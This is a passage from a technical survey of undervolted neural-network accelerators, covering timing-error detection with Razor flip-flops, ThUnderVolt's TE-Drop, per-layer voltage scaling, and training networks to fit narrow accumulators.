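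ResNet-50 and Inception lost accuracy sooner than the other three networks. Salami and colleagues attribute this to their larger number of parameters, but AlexNet has more than twice as many megabytes of parameters as either, and they did not single it out. Another possible reason is that ResNet-50 and Inception had to choose among 1,000 classes, while the others chose among two or ten. With more classes, a smaller error may be enough to give a wrong class the highest score.

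At 0.54 V, slowing the clock to 200 MHz restored the networks' full accuracy. This is good evidence that the failures were timing errors, because a slower clock gives late signals more time to arrive. Compared with running at 0.57 V and 333 MHz, throughput fell by 30 percent and power by 44 percent, so the accelerator did 25 percent more operations per watt. Salami and colleagues still preferred the faster setting, using a measure that rewards speed as well as low energy use.

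Between 34 and 52 °C, a warmer FPGA made fewer errors below Vmin, whereas the graphics cards needed more voltage when they were hotter. Heat slows transistors in one way but speeds them up in another, by lowering the threshold voltage at which they begin to conduct. The second effect matters more when the supply voltage is close to the threshold. At 50 °C, the image classifier GoogleNet ran at 0.565 V with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the temperature range was narrow, and Vmin hardly changed.

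Shrinking the network also made it somewhat more fragile. When the team tested the classifier VGGNet with weights of 4 to 8 bits, versions with fewer bits lost more accuracy at low voltage. A version with its least useful connections removed crashed at 0.555 V instead of 0.54 V. Yüksel and colleagues found that fewer bits helped when the faults were in stored weights. At their lowest voltage, a small digit-recognition network reached 60 percent accuracy with 4-bit weights and 14 percent with 8-bit weights.

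Both results may be right. Shorter weights occupy fewer memory cells and so contain fewer faults, but simulations by Maras and colleagues suggest that shortening an accumulator's inputs hardly changes the chance of an error. A network with fewer bits would then have about as many arithmetic errors and less precision to spare.

### How abruptly errors begin

In *Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing*, Rinkinen, Safarpour and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly outputs fail once errors start by undervolting a matrix multiplier that decodes radio signals. The board's nominal voltage was 1.0 V, and at 100 MHz the first errors appeared at 0.807 V. At that voltage the multiplier used 36 percent less power than at 1.0 V, almost exactly what the V² law predicts. Lowering the voltage by another 7 mV, to 0.80 V, raised the share of wrongly decoded bits from 4 percent to almost 70 percent.

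The multiplier did not crash until 0.73 V, so for most of the range below its first error it kept running and produced useless output. Slower clocks moved both limits down, and at 50 and 25 MHz the gap between them was much smaller:

| Clock | First error | Crash | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 MHz | 0.807 V | 0.730 V | 77 mV |
| 75 MHz | 0.765 V | 0.680 V | 85 mV |
| 50 MHz | 0.695 V | 0.670 V | 25 mV |
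| 25 MHz | 0.633 V | 0.620 V | 13 mV |

The first-error voltages come from only a hundred runs at each setting, so rarer errors may have begun at slightly higher voltages. The multiplier used floating-point numbers, so that format alone does not guarantee small errors, although Omidi and colleagues saw mild mantissa flips on a graphics card.

### When arithmetic survives and control logic fails

The datapath consists of the circuits that carry and process numbers. Control logic directs these circuits by determining which step comes next and when data should move. *VeSGA* reports separately how the datapath and the control logic failed.

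VeSGA classifies graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds, without a neural network. It gives each node in a graph a string of 8,192 bits and updates every bit by a majority vote that includes the node's neighbors. It then counts the 1s at each position across the graph, and software compares those counts with the average for each class. Six identical processing units compute the majority votes on a 16-nanometer chip from the same family as the one Salami and colleagues used.

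Undervolting from 0.85 V to 0.65 V left the results for all 7,538 graphs unchanged at the original clock speed. It also halved the dynamic energy per graph, a slightly larger saving than the 42 percent predicted by the V² law. Dynamic energy excludes the power the board draws while idle, which was 12.7 W at nominal voltage, so the saving for the whole system is smaller.

With the voltage still at 0.65 V, the first errors appeared at a clock speed of 214 MHz, in a single group of 64 bit positions in one of the six units. Accuracy did not change on any of the six datasets, and each graph took 12 percent less time. At 230 MHz the same unit had errors in most of its bit positions, but accuracy on five of the datasets stayed within one standard deviation of its usual variation between test splits. This is a loose standard, because on the smallest dataset that deviation was almost nine percentage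 points.

The datapath tolerated errors well because each wrong bit was one of 8,192 with equal weight, so no single error could be large. In a simulation, randomly flipping one bit in ten reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. In a neural network's accumulator, however, one wrong high-order bit can outweigh the rest of the sum. VeSGA's results are therefore weak evidence that a neural network would tolerate similar error rates.

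The control logic tolerated timing errors much less well. Although a majority vote can mask a wrong bit, a missing "ready" signal can leave a circuit waiting forever. At 230 MHz, the run on the sixth dataset hung because the exchange of signals that assigns each graph to a free processing unit failed. At 250 MHz, a second unit failed, and the circuit that moves data to and from memory locked up. Restoring the board required reprogramming the FPGA.

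Other experiments avoided this problem by protecting the control logic. Chamberlin and colleagues ran the processor that managed their test at its normal speed, separated it from the overclocked array with buffers, and reset the array after every calculation. Rinkinen and colleagues also ran their control program on a processor at normal voltage. Salami and colleagues lowered a supply that powered both the accelerator's control circuits and its arithmetic circuits, and their chips stopped responding about 0.03 V below the voltage at which accuracy first dropped. An accelerator meant to run below Vmin may therefore need a separate, higher voltage for its control logic, or more slack in those circuits, even if its network can tolerate many arithmetic errors.

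## ThUnderVolt: dropping one operation to repair another

Keeping the control logic at a safe voltage lets an undervolted accelerator run, but its sums can still be wrong. Razor flip-flops can detect these errors, but the usual response, pausing to redo the failed step, is too slow when tens of thousands of MAC units work in lockstep. ThUnderVolt, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the same detection with a different response. When one unit makes a timing error, the next unit skips its own operation and passes on the corrected sum.

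ThUnderVolt tested the idea on a simulated array of 256 by 256 MAC units, modeled on Google's TPU. Design software turned a description of the array into logic gates from a 45-nanometer library, and a simulator tracked the delay of each gate as data from real networks passed through. Later designs for large undervolted arrays have used ThUnderVolt as a baseline.

### How a Razor flip-flop catches a late signal

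A flip-flop stores one bit, and a register is a row of flip-flops. Ernst, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Razor*, proposed adding a second storage element, called a shadow latch, to each flip-flop that might receive its signal late. The circuit works as follows:

1. At the clock edge, the main flip-flop stores whatever value is at its input.
2. Half a clock period later, the shadow latch stores the value at the same input. A late signal has now had time to arrive.
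3. A comparator checks the two stored values. If they match, the computation carries on.
4. If they differ, the comparator raises an error signal, and the main flip-flop takes the value from the shadow latch at the next clock edge.

By then the next stage has started working on the wrong value, so the processor discards that work and repeats it with the right one. In the simplest version this adds one clock cycle. The late stage does not have to run again, because the shadow latch already holds its correct result.

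The method works only if the shadow latch always captures the correct value. The voltage must therefore stay high enough for the slowest signal to arrive within about one and a half clock periods. Signals must not arrive too early either, because a fast result from the next calculation could overwrite the old one before the shadow latch samples it. Designers prevent this by adding delay to the fast paths. In Ernst and colleagues' prototype processor, the added delay increased power consumption by less than 3 percent. Only 192 of the processor's 2,408 flip-flops needed a shadow latch, since the others received their signals early enough at any voltage the design allowed.

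Razor saves energy by removing the guardband, because the chip can lower its voltage until errors appear instead of relying on a worst-case estimate. It can save more by going slightly below that point if errors are rare enough that repairing them uses little energy. In a follow-up article, *Razor: Circuit-Level Correction of Timing Errors*, Ernst, Das and colleagues (2004) measured how quickly errors increase as voltage falls in an 18-bit multiplier on an FPGA. At 90 MHz, the first errors appeared at 1.54 V. At 1.52 V the multiplier made about one error in 1.8 billion operations, and the rate did not reach 5 percent until 1.34 V. At an error rate of 1.3 percent, the multiplier used 22 percent less energy than at the lowest error-free voltage.

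That rise is much more gradual than in the previous section's radio decoder, where a 7 mV drop ruined most of the output. One difference is that the multiplier test counted errors per operation, while the decoder test counted wrong bits in finished outputs, each of which depended on many operations.

### Why repeating the failed step does not scale

In a systolic array, every unit expects its inputs on a particular clock cycle. If one unit pauses to repair a sum, all the others have to pause too, or the activations and partial sums will no longer line up. The number that matters is therefore the chance that at least one unit in the whole array makes an error in a given cycle. The formula from the first section, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives this chance if N is the number of units instead of the number of operations per output. With one error per 100,000 operations and 65,536 units, the result is 1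 − 0.99999^65,536, or about 48 percent. A small accelerator with eight units would hardly notice the same error rate:

| Timing error rate per unit | Cycles with an error, 8 units | Cycles with an error, 65,536 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 6.3% |
| 0.001% | 0.008% | 48% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 99.9% |

If each repair takes one extra cycle, an error in 48 percent of cycles makes the computation 48 percent longer. With a more realistic repair time of five cycles, the computation takes 3.4 times as long as it would without errors. The formula may overestimate the slowdown, because real errors are not independent. Units in the same row of the array receive the same activations, so their errors may cluster in fewer cycles.

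Even so, the energy used for repairs rises too quickly for undervolting to save much. In the simulated array, the timing error rate was 0.01 percent at 85 percent of nominal voltage. By the V² law, each cycle then uses about 72 percent of its normal dynamic energy. But nearly every cycle needs a repair, and if the extra cycle uses as much energy as an ordinary one, the total is 144 percent of normal. Zhang and colleagues found that even an ideal system with one-cycle repairs could save at most 20 percent of the energy on any of their four networks. This is roughly the saving the V² law gives at 90 percent of nominal voltage, where the first errors appeared.

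ThUnderVolt also considers a system in which each unit sends a pause signal only to its neighbors. This avoids sending one signal across the whole chip in a single cycle, but it saves no time. The pause spreads from unit to unit until it reaches the edge of the array, where it delays the inputs to all 256 rows.

### Why ignoring the errors also fails

Error propagation has no such delays, because the array never stops. But the wrong values are too large. At 85 percent of nominal voltage, Zhang and colleagues compared the faulty and correct activations in the third layer of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Only one operation in 10,000 had a timing error, yet the root-mean-square error was 33.9 times the average correct activation. (The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so a few very large errors can dominate it.)

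A rough calculation puts the typical error in an affected output at about 200 times the average activation. Each output of that layer adds up 256 products, so about 2.5 percent of outputs would contain at least one timing error. Errors in so few outputs would have to be that large for the root-mean-square error to reach 33.9 times the average activation. This fits the carry-chain example, in which adding 1 to −1 gave −131,072.

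As a result, accuracy fell sharply on all four networks once the voltage dropped below 90 percent of nominal. An earlier study by other researchers had also found large accuracy losses at timing error rates as low as 0.1 percent.

### TE-Drop, cycle by cycle

ThUnderVolt's repair method, TE-Drop, relies on most weights in a trained network being small. A single product therefore contributes little to an output, and losing one does far less harm than storing a wrong high-order bit.

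Take a chain of four MAC units with weights 2, −3, 4 and 1 and activations 1, 2, 3 and 2. The products are 2, −6, 12 and 2, so the running total should go from 2 to −4 to 8 to 10. The third addition changes the total from negative to positive, which requires a long carry. Suppose the carry gets through only bits 0 to 16 before the clock ticks.

In cycle 3, the third unit adds 12 to −4. At the end of the cycle, its main register stores −131,064 instead of 8. In cycle 4, the fourth unit begins adding its own product, 2, to this wrong total. Halfway through the cycle, the third unit's shadow register captures the correct 8, and the comparator raises the error signal. This signal switches a multiplexer in the fourth unit, a circuit that selects one of two inputs, to the corrected 8 instead of the unit's own sum. At the end of cycle 4, the fourth unit stores 8, and the array continues without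 a pause.

| Unit | Product | Correct total | Total if the error passes | Total with TE-Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −6 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | −131,064 | 8 (corrected in cycle 4) |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | −131,062 | 8 |

The final result is wrong by 2 instead of 131,072. For a chain of N units, the output is

y = w₁a₁e₀ + w₂a₂e₁ + … + w_N a_N e_(N−1)

where w and a are the weights and activations, and e is 0 if the unit with that number made an error and 1 if it did not. The first unit has no predecessor, so e₀ is always 1. In the example e₃ is 0, which removes the fourth product and leaves 2 − 6 + 12 = 8. A dropped product of two signed 8-bit numbers can never change the output by more than 16,384, whereas an unrepaired error in a 24-bit accumulator can change it by millions.

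The correction has to reach the next unit within half a clock period. The simulated design met this limit easily, since producing the error signal took 16.7 percent of a clock period and the multiplexer took another 2 percent. Only 14 of the 40 flip-flops in each MAC unit needed a shadow, which increased power by about 3.35 percent.

Zhang and colleagues compare TE-Drop with dropout and DropConnect, two training methods that randomly remove neurons or connections so that a network does not depend too heavily on any of them. The comparison is loose because dropout normally applies only during training, while TE-Drop removes products when the network is in use. The dropped products are also not really random, since each one follows a slow addition. If timing errors repeat as they did in the FPGA experiments, TE-Drop would tend to remove the same products every time the network processes the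 same image.

### A separate voltage for each layer

The timing error rate varied widely between layers of the same network. At 65 percent of nominal voltage, the lowest setting in the study, the worst layer in a network had 2 to 20 times as many errors per operation as the best. The later layers had the most errors in the two smaller networks, while the error rate fell with depth in the two larger ones.

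With a single voltage for the whole network, the layer with the most errors limits the savings on all the others. ThUnderVolt therefore sets a separate voltage for each layer. The designer chooses a total error budget, and an algorithm divides it up:

1. Sort the layers by their timing error rate at the lowest allowed voltage, starting with the fewest errors.
2. For the next layer in the list, divide the remaining budget by the number of layers that still need a voltage. This gives the layer's target.
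3. Choose the lowest allowed voltage at which the layer's error rate stays within the target.
4. Subtract that error rate from the remaining budget and return to step 2.

Suppose three layers share a budget of 12 percentage points. The first has an error rate of 1 percent at the lowest voltage, below its target of 4 percent, so it uses 1 point and leaves 11 for the other two. The second layer's target is then 5.5 percent. If its error rate at the lowest voltage is 5 percent, it leaves 6 points for the third layer, which can then run at a lower voltage than it could with the 4 points it would get under an equal split. Starting with the least error-prone layers makes their unused share available to the more error-prone ones.

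The algorithm needs each layer's error rate at every voltage. Simulation can supply these rates, but transistor speeds differ from chip to chip. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring each chip separately, with counters that add up the error signals from all the MAC units. They estimate that the counters would occupy less than 10 percent of the area and use no power after the measurements. They do not discuss how long the supply would take to settle at a new voltage between layers.

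### The energy savings

The study used four networks with 8-bit arithmetic. For each one, the researchers chose the settings that saved the most energy while costing less than 1 percent of accuracy:

| Task | Network | Accuracy at nominal voltage | Energy saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Four fully connected layers | 98.15% | 56% |
| News categories (Reuters) | Four fully connected layers | 91.32% | 56% |
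| Speech recognition (TIMIT) | Four fully connected layers | 73.91% | 50% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | AlexNet | 76.33% (correct class among the top five) | 36.3% |

TE-Drop kept accuracy within this limit at timing error rates above 10 percent. With all of the array's units busy, such a rate means that more than 6,500 of them make an error in an average cycle. Setting the voltage separately for each layer always did better than using one voltage for the whole network.

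ThUnderVolt also saved energy when combined with zero-skipping, a common technique that avoids multiplications where the weight or activation is zero. ThUnderVolt cut the energy of the remaining operations by 34 to 58 percent. Together, the two methods saved 73 to 89 percent compared with an array that used neither.

These savings apply only to the MAC array. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the array uses about 80 percent of the chip's power, excluding peripherals. On that estimate, a 56 percent saving in the array would be about 45 percent for the chip, and the 36.3 percent saving on ImageNet would be about 29 percent. The energy model also seems to leave out leakage and the extra power for the Razor flip-flops, because its highest saving, 57.75 percent, is exactly what the V² law gives at 65 percent of nominal voltage.

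The accuracy results come from small samples, with 256 inputs used to choose the voltages and 1,536 to test them. A loss of 1 percent on 256 inputs is only two or three more wrong answers. The networks were small and old even in 2018, and AlexNet dates from 2012. On ImageNet, ThUnderVolt ran only the convolutional layers, although these accounted for more than 90 percent of the computation.

Simulating one ImageNet image in full would have taken eight hours on a 40-core server. The team therefore simulated 32 of the array's 256 columns and added random errors to the other 224 at the same rate. This approximation matters less for TE-Drop than for error propagation, because TE-Drop discards the wrong value, so only the location of the error matters. But if real errors tend to hit particular weights or inputs, random placement could make the network look more tolerant than it is.

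The team simulated variation between transistors, using 50 virtual chips with a 5 percent spread, and found the same average savings. Maras and colleagues, however, found that systolic arrays routinely use their slowest paths. If they are right, the simulation does not settle how ThUnderVolt would behave on a chip with some very slow units.

### Errors that arrive too late to detect

TE-Drop cannot repair an error that the shadow flip-flop misses. If a signal takes more than one and a half clock periods to arrive, both samples may be wrong in the same way, and the comparator will detect no error. The wrong sum then passes down the column uncorrected.

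This could matter at ThUnderVolt's lowest voltages. With the delay formula and example values from the first section, a path that just meets the deadline at 90 percent of nominal voltage would take about 1.7 clock periods at 65 percent. It would reach the 1.5-period limit at roughly 70 percent of nominal, where the V² law gives a saving of about 51 percent. By this estimate, the ImageNet run would stay within the limit, but the runs that saved 56 percent on MNIST and Reuters would not. The example values do not describe the 45-nanometer library in the study, so the voltage at which the path reaches the limit may differ. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many errors came too late to detect.

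Gundi, Pandey and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Implementing a Timing Error-Resilient and Energy-Efficient Near-Threshold Hardware Accelerator*. They simulated a TPU-like array at 0.45 V, close to the threshold voltage of its transistors. Its highest error-free clock speed was 67.5 MHz, about a tenth of the 700 MHz they give for a TPU at normal voltage. When they raised the clock speed, all the methods they tested protected accuracy equally well up to 1.36 times the initial 67.5 MHz. At higher speeds, more signals arrived too late to detect, and TE-Drop also lost accuracy because it dropped too many products.

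Their design, PREDITOR, first changes how errors are repaired. A modified Razor flip-flop sends the corrected sum to the next unit early enough for that unit to add its own product. This is possible because a unit doesn't need the incoming sum until it has finished its multiplication. No product is lost, but this repair still depends on detecting the error.

PREDITOR handles undetectable errors by raising the voltage when they are most likely. Data moves through a systolic array as a diagonal wave, so few units are active at the start and end of a matrix multiplication and many are active in the middle. The number of errors rises and falls in the same way, and in most of the simulations it roughly followed a bell curve, with about 68 percent in the middle third of the cycles. PREDITOR counts errors during the first part of the run, predicts when the peak will come, and raises the active units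 to 0.6 V until the peak has passed.

On five of eight datasets, the design kept the average accuracy loss under 3 percent at up to five times the starting clock speed. Gundi and colleagues report three to five times the performance of TE-Drop, with 7.7 percent more area and 2.5 percent more power. But the design left about a third of undetectable errors uncorrected, and accuracy fell on two datasets where many errors occurred outside the boosted period. The results come entirely from simulation, and the design assumes that the supply can switch between 0.45 V and 0.6 V in a single clock cycle.

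*GreenTPU* (2019) had earlier used the same kind of voltage boost differently. According to *Approximate Computing Survey, Part II* (2023), a control unit tracks the input patterns that have caused errors and raises the voltage of the next MAC units in the array, which prevents further errors from the same sequence of activations. *GreenTPU* reports two to three times the performance of an existing error-handling method for TPUs near threshold voltage, with little loss of accuracy. The approach depends on the same inputs causing errors repeatedly, and the FPGA tests support this assumption.

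### Making the simulations faster

Simulating timing gate by gate was slow in all these studies. In *FATE*, Zhang and Garg (2018) estimated that a full simulation of AlexNet on 256 images would take 384 hours. That is 1.5 hours per image, compared with eight in the ThUnderVolt paper. They tested two ways to shorten the simulation.

One way to speed up simulation was to simulate only 32 of the 256 columns, as in ThUnderVolt, which made it eight times as fast. The other was to train a small neural network, DelayNet, to predict how long a MAC unit would take. Its inputs are the weight and the current and previous values of the activation and partial sum. The previous values matter because a circuit's delay depends on which signals change. DelayNet was 3 to 58.6 times as fast as full simulation, with the largest gain on the largest network that could be checked.

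On the three smaller networks, both methods estimated accuracy to within 2 percent of the full simulation. This supports the sampling that ThUnderVolt used on ImageNet, although Zhang and Garg could not check the estimate for AlexNet because the full simulation would have taken too long.

The faster simulations made it possible to compare two ways of storing negative numbers. In two's complement, nearly all the upper bits of a small number flip when its sign changes. Sign-magnitude notation stores size and sign separately, so most of a small number's upper bits stay at zero. With TE-Drop on AlexNet, sign-magnitude arithmetic saved 18 percent more energy for the same accuracy.

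### From test chips to products

Tests on real chips have shown that Razor works in small designs. *A Self-Tuning DVS Processor* (Das, Roberts and colleagues, 2006) reports that 33 chips used an average of 50 percent less energy than they would need under worst-case assumptions, at an error rate of 0.1 percent. *A Power efficient 32bit ARM Processor using Timing error Detection* (Bull, Dasika and colleagues) reports a later test of 87 samples of an ARM processor, which cut power by 52 percent at 1 GHz.

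The closest precedent for ThUnderVolt is a neural-network chip that Whatmough, Lee and colleagues (2017) presented in *A 28nm SoC with a 1.2GHz 568nJ/Prediction Sparse Deep-Neural-Network Engine*. It had eight MAC units, each working on a different output, instead of a systolic array. *DNN Engine* (2018), a longer paper on the same chip, gives detailed measurements for a digit classifier with the same layer sizes as the one in the ThUnderVolt study.

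At 667 MHz the chip had a nominal voltage of 0.9 V. The first late signals appeared at 0.77 V, where the chip used 30 percent less power. Accuracy stayed at 98.36 percent down to 0.715 V, for a total energy saving of about 40 percent. Most of the saving therefore came from removing the guardband, before any errors occurred.

The chip kept its accuracy even when the Razor circuits flagged more than 10 percent of values as late, but a late sum was not necessarily wrong. Whatmough and colleagues found that the network tolerated accumulator errors poorly, because a wrong total persists through all later additions. They used latches that stay open briefly after the clock edge, so that a late sum could still enter the accumulator. This worked because the next addition did not need the sum until later in the cycle. For weights read from memory, the chip set any late bit to zero, which usually made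 the weight smaller. It also used sign-magnitude weights, so fewer high-order bits changed from one weight to the next.

ThUnderVolt, GreenTPU and PREDITOR remained simulated designs, and no accelerator on the market is publicly known to use TE-Drop. In 2014, Beer, Cannizzaro and colleagues wrote in *Metastability in Better-Than-Worst-Case Designs* that industry had not succeeded in using Razor-style methods. They blamed metastability, which occurs when a signal changes almost exactly at the clock edge. The flip-flop can then hover between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time. If it settles on the right value too late for the next stage, the comparator may report no error even though that stage stores a wrong result.

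Ernst and colleagues included a circuit to detect metastability, but they acknowledged that the error signal itself could, very rarely, become metastable. Engineers usually let such a signal settle for several clock cycles. A processor can do this if it can return to an earlier checkpoint and rerun the affected instructions. TE-Drop cannot wait, because the next unit has to choose between two sums before the current cycle ends. The problem would also arise often, since thousands of units would be receiving late signals in every cycle. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss metastability, and a simulation that treats every signal as either 0 or 1 would not reveal it.

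## Designs that keep errors out of the high-order bits

TE-Drop deals with a wrong sum after it appears. Other designs act earlier, by changing the order of the additions, the voltage or the network itself. These changes are meant to keep late signals from reaching the high-order bits, or to make the network work without those bits. The results below all come from simulated circuits or error models, not from manufactured chips.

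### Adding the positive products first

*READ* finds that timing errors become more common when partial sums change sign more often. A dot product's terms can be added in any order without changing the result, so software can choose an order with few sign changes.

Many image networks pass their activations through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The sign of each product then depends only on the weight. If the array processes all the non-negative weights first and the negative ones afterwards, the partial sum rises from zero and then falls. It changes sign once if the final result is negative, and never otherwise. Take four products that add up to 6:

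| Order | Products | Partial sums, starting from 0 | Sign changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −6, 8, −5, 9 | −6, 2, −3, 6 | 4 |
| Positive first | 8, 9, −6, −5 | 8, 17, 11, 6 | 0 |

This is harder in a systolic array, because several columns use the same activations in the same order. Each column has its own weights, so an activation may be multiplied by a positive weight in one column and a negative weight in the next. READ therefore groups outputs whose weights have similar patterns of signs and finds one order for each group. Software can sort the weights in advance, so the chip only needs a table of memory addresses to fetch the activations in the new order. The table takes up less than 2 kilobytes for a layer with 1,024 input channels.

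The researchers simulated an array with 16 rows and 4 columns in a 15-nanometer process, assuming ten years of ageing and 5 percent fluctuations in voltage and temperature. Sorting alone reduced the timing error rate by an average factor of 4.9. Grouping the outputs before sorting raised the average to 7.8, and the best layer reached 37.9. In the first section's example, where timing errors affected nearly 10 percent of outputs, a 7.8-fold reduction would lower that share to about 1.3 percent.

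READ makes bad outputs rarer, but the remaining errors can be as large as before. The benefit also shrank when more columns had to share an order, and four columns is far fewer than the 256 in the original TPU. In many transformers, activations can be negative, so the sign of the weight no longer determines the sign of the product. READ does not report how much energy its method would save at a lower voltage.

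### Lowering the voltage only for the low-order bits

*GAVINA* (Fornt, Fontova-Musté et al., 2025) describes an accelerator that processes numbers bit by bit, so that it can use different voltages for different bits. A binary number is a sum of powers of two, so the product of two 4-bit numbers splits into 16 one-bit products, one for each pair of bits.

GAVINA handles one pair of bit positions per clock cycle. For each output, it takes up to 576 activations with their weights and counts how many have a 1 in both positions. It then multiplies the count by the value of that pair and adds the result to a running total. With 4-bit numbers, the lowest pair has a value of 1 × 1 = 1 and the highest has a value of 8 × 8 = 64.

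Timing errors still tend to hit the top bits of each count, but their effect on the total depends on the pair. An error in the top bit changes the total by 512 for the lowest pair and by 32,768 for the highest. GAVINA therefore computes the most significant pairs at 0.55 V, where signals arrive in time, and the rest at 0.35 V. The accumulators and control logic always run at a safe voltage.

GAVINA also addresses metastability, which ThUnderVolt left unsolved. Fornt and colleagues estimate that, at 100 MHz, a single unprotected flip-flop receiving late signals would fail about once every microsecond. They pass the counts through synchronizers, which give each signal extra time to settle, and calculate an average of more than 10^70 years between failures. Unlike TE-Drop, GAVINA can tolerate this delay, because the counts only move forward to the accumulators.

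In a simulated 12-nanometer layout running at 50 MHz, undervolting part of the accelerator cut that part's power by a factor of up to 3.5. The whole accelerator became at most 1.96 times as energy-efficient, because the memories and other circuits used as much power as before, and the setting that achieved this reduced accuracy. Choosing settings separately for each layer made the accelerator 20 percent more efficient on the image classifier ResNet-18, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Even without undervolting, going from 8-bit to 2-bit numbers made the accelerator about 13 times as efficient, although such short numbers also reduce accuracy.

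The accuracy results come from a statistical model of the errors, because a gate-level simulation of one small image took about two hours. The model's error measure was within 8 percent of the gate-level result on average. Fornt and colleagues did not design the power supply that would switch between the two voltages, so the efficiency figures presumably leave out its losses. They cite converters that can change their output by more than 100 mV per nanosecond. At that rate, the 0.2 V step would take about 2 nanoseconds of the 20-nanosecond clock cycle.

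A related design protects individual bits instead of changing their voltage. *Precision and Performance-Aware Voltage Scaling in DNN Accelerators* (Rathore, Milder and Salman, 2023) estimates how likely each output bit is to fail and applies error detection and correction only to selected bits. For a 256 by 256 array at 0.7 GHz, the paper reports that lowering the voltage from 0.9 V to 0.5 V cut energy by 79.4 percent and accuracy by 0.29 percent. The V² law predicts an energy saving of only 69 percent, so the total probably includes savings from lower leakage.

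### One faulty unit in a 2-nanometer array

Maras and colleagues accept that the high-order bits will be wrong and train the network to work without them. They laid out a 32-by-32 array of MAC units with a 2-nanometer design kit from the research institute imec. Each unit has 8-bit inputs and a 24-bit accumulator, and keeps the partial sum for one output in place. The nominal voltage is 0.7 V, and the target clock speed is 2 GHz.

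Allowing for manufacturing variation lowered the array's safe speed at 0.5 V from 1.3 GHz to 1.0 GHz, which is half the target. To recover some of the lost speed, the researchers simulated the array at clock speeds above 1.0 GHz.

Gate-level simulations showed how often each accumulator bit was wrong. When errors with the same distribution were added to the intermediate results of ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, errors in a single MAC unit were enough to reduce its accuracy to 0 percent. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1 percent.

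One faulty unit out of 1,024 computes only about 0.1 percent of a layer's outputs, but each of those outputs feeds into many sums in the next layer. The errors can also be large, since flipping the accumulator's second-highest bit changes the sum by about 4.2 million, or 256 times the largest product of two signed 8-bit numbers.

When threshold voltage varies by up to three standard deviations, the errors spread from the top 7 bits down to about the 12th. Slow transistors near the start of a carry chain delay every bit above them, so more of the sum is unfinished at the clock edge.

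### Why four-bit inputs are no safer

Maras and colleagues found that shortening the inputs from 8 bits to 4 does not make errors less likely, because the accumulator is still 24 bits wide. Even a small negative product has a 1 in every upper bit, and all of those bits switch when the next product is positive.

Smaller inputs also help by keeping the correct total small. A sum of 256 products of signed 4-bit numbers always fits in 16 bits, while the same sum with 8-bit numbers may need all 24. If the total fits in 16 bits, the 8 bits above them only repeat the sign, so the chip can ignore them.

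### Masking the unsafe bits

Ignoring the upper bits works because carries only move upward, so an error in a high bit cannot spread to the bits below it. When the accumulator in the first section's example stored −131,072 instead of 0, its lowest 14 bits were still all 0. A chip that reads only those 14 bits, and treats the highest of them as the sign, gets the correct result.

Maras and colleagues add a programmable mask that removes the unsafe bits from each accumulator's output. They also stop the clock for the registers that hold those bits. This saves energy, since registers and the clock network use about 35 percent of the array's power. It should also prevent metastability in the masked bits, because a register without a clock does not sample its input. The extra circuits increase the area by 1.7 percent. The accumulator keeps all 24 bits, so a layer that needs them can still use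 them at a lower clock speed.

The number of safe bits at 0.5 V depends on the clock:

| Clock | Safe bits | Power | Energy per cycle | Energy-delay product (0.7 V = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 GHz | 24 | 90 mW | 90 pJ | 1.45 |
| 1.2 GHz | 22 | 109 mW | 91 pJ | 1.24 |
| 1.4 GHz | 19 | 117 mW | 84 pJ | 0.99 |
| 1.6 GHz | 17 | 124 mW | 78 pJ | 0.80 |
| 1.8 GHz | 14 | 125 mW | 69 pJ | 0.63 |
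| 2.0 GHz | 11 | 120 mW | 60 pJ | 0.49 |

Energy per cycle is power divided by clock frequency. The array draws 254 mW at 0.7 V, or about 127 picojoules (pJ) per cycle at 2 GHz. The energy-delay product is the energy a task uses multiplied by the time it takes, and lower is better.

At 2.0 GHz and 0.5 V, the array is as fast as at nominal voltage and uses less than half the power. But every total must then fit in 11 bits, which hold numbers from −1,024 to 1,023, and even a single product of two 8-bit numbers can fall outside that range. Software can therefore choose a separate clock speed for each layer before the network goes into use.

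### Training a network to stay within the limit

An ordinary network will not keep its totals within 14 bits, so Maras and colleagues retrain it to do so. They use a rule from Colbert, Pappalardo and colleagues (2024), in *A2Q+*, who wanted to make accumulators narrower and cheaper and were not concerned with timing errors. For each output, the absolute values of the weights, stored as integers, may add up to at most

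(2^P − 2) / (2^N − 1)

where P is the number of accumulator bits and N is the number of bits in each activation. The rule assumes that the positive and negative weights cancel exactly.

The proof starts with S, the sum of the absolute weights. Since the weights sum to zero, the positive ones add up to S/2 and the negative ones to −S/2. The total is largest when every positive weight is multiplied by the highest possible activation and every negative weight by the lowest. The highest and lowest N-bit activations differ by 2^N − 1, so the largest total is S/2 × (2^N − 1). This must not exceed 2^(P−1) − 1, the largest number a signed P-bit accumulator can hold. Solving for S gives the limit. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the most negative total.

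For P = 14, the numerator is 16,382, so the limit is about 64 with 8-bit activations (16,382 / 255) and about 1,092 with 4-bit activations (16,382 / 15).

A limit of 64 is very tight. An output that depends on 3 by 3 positions in 64 channels has 576 weights. With 8-bit activations, at most 64 of those weights could be nonzero, and all 64 would have to be 1 or −1. With 4-bit activations, the average absolute weight could be about 1.9. Four-bit activations therefore make the limit 17 times higher, but they do not make timing errors less likely.

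The assumption that the weights cancel also matters. If they were all positive and added up to 64, and every activation were 255, the highest unsigned 8-bit value, the total would be 16,320, which exceeds the largest signed 14-bit number, 8,191. Colbert and colleagues prevent this overflow by subtracting the average weight for each output and rounding the results toward zero, and they prove that the total then always fits. The earlier method *A2Q* (2023) works even if the weights do not cancel, but its limit in this example would be only about 32.

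Maras and colleagues enforce the rule less strictly, by adding a penalty during training whenever an output's absolute weights exceed the limit. The penalty does not make the weights cancel, so the method is guaranteed to prevent overflow only if they happen to cancel.

The full procedure combines this training with shorter numbers and slower clocks where necessary:

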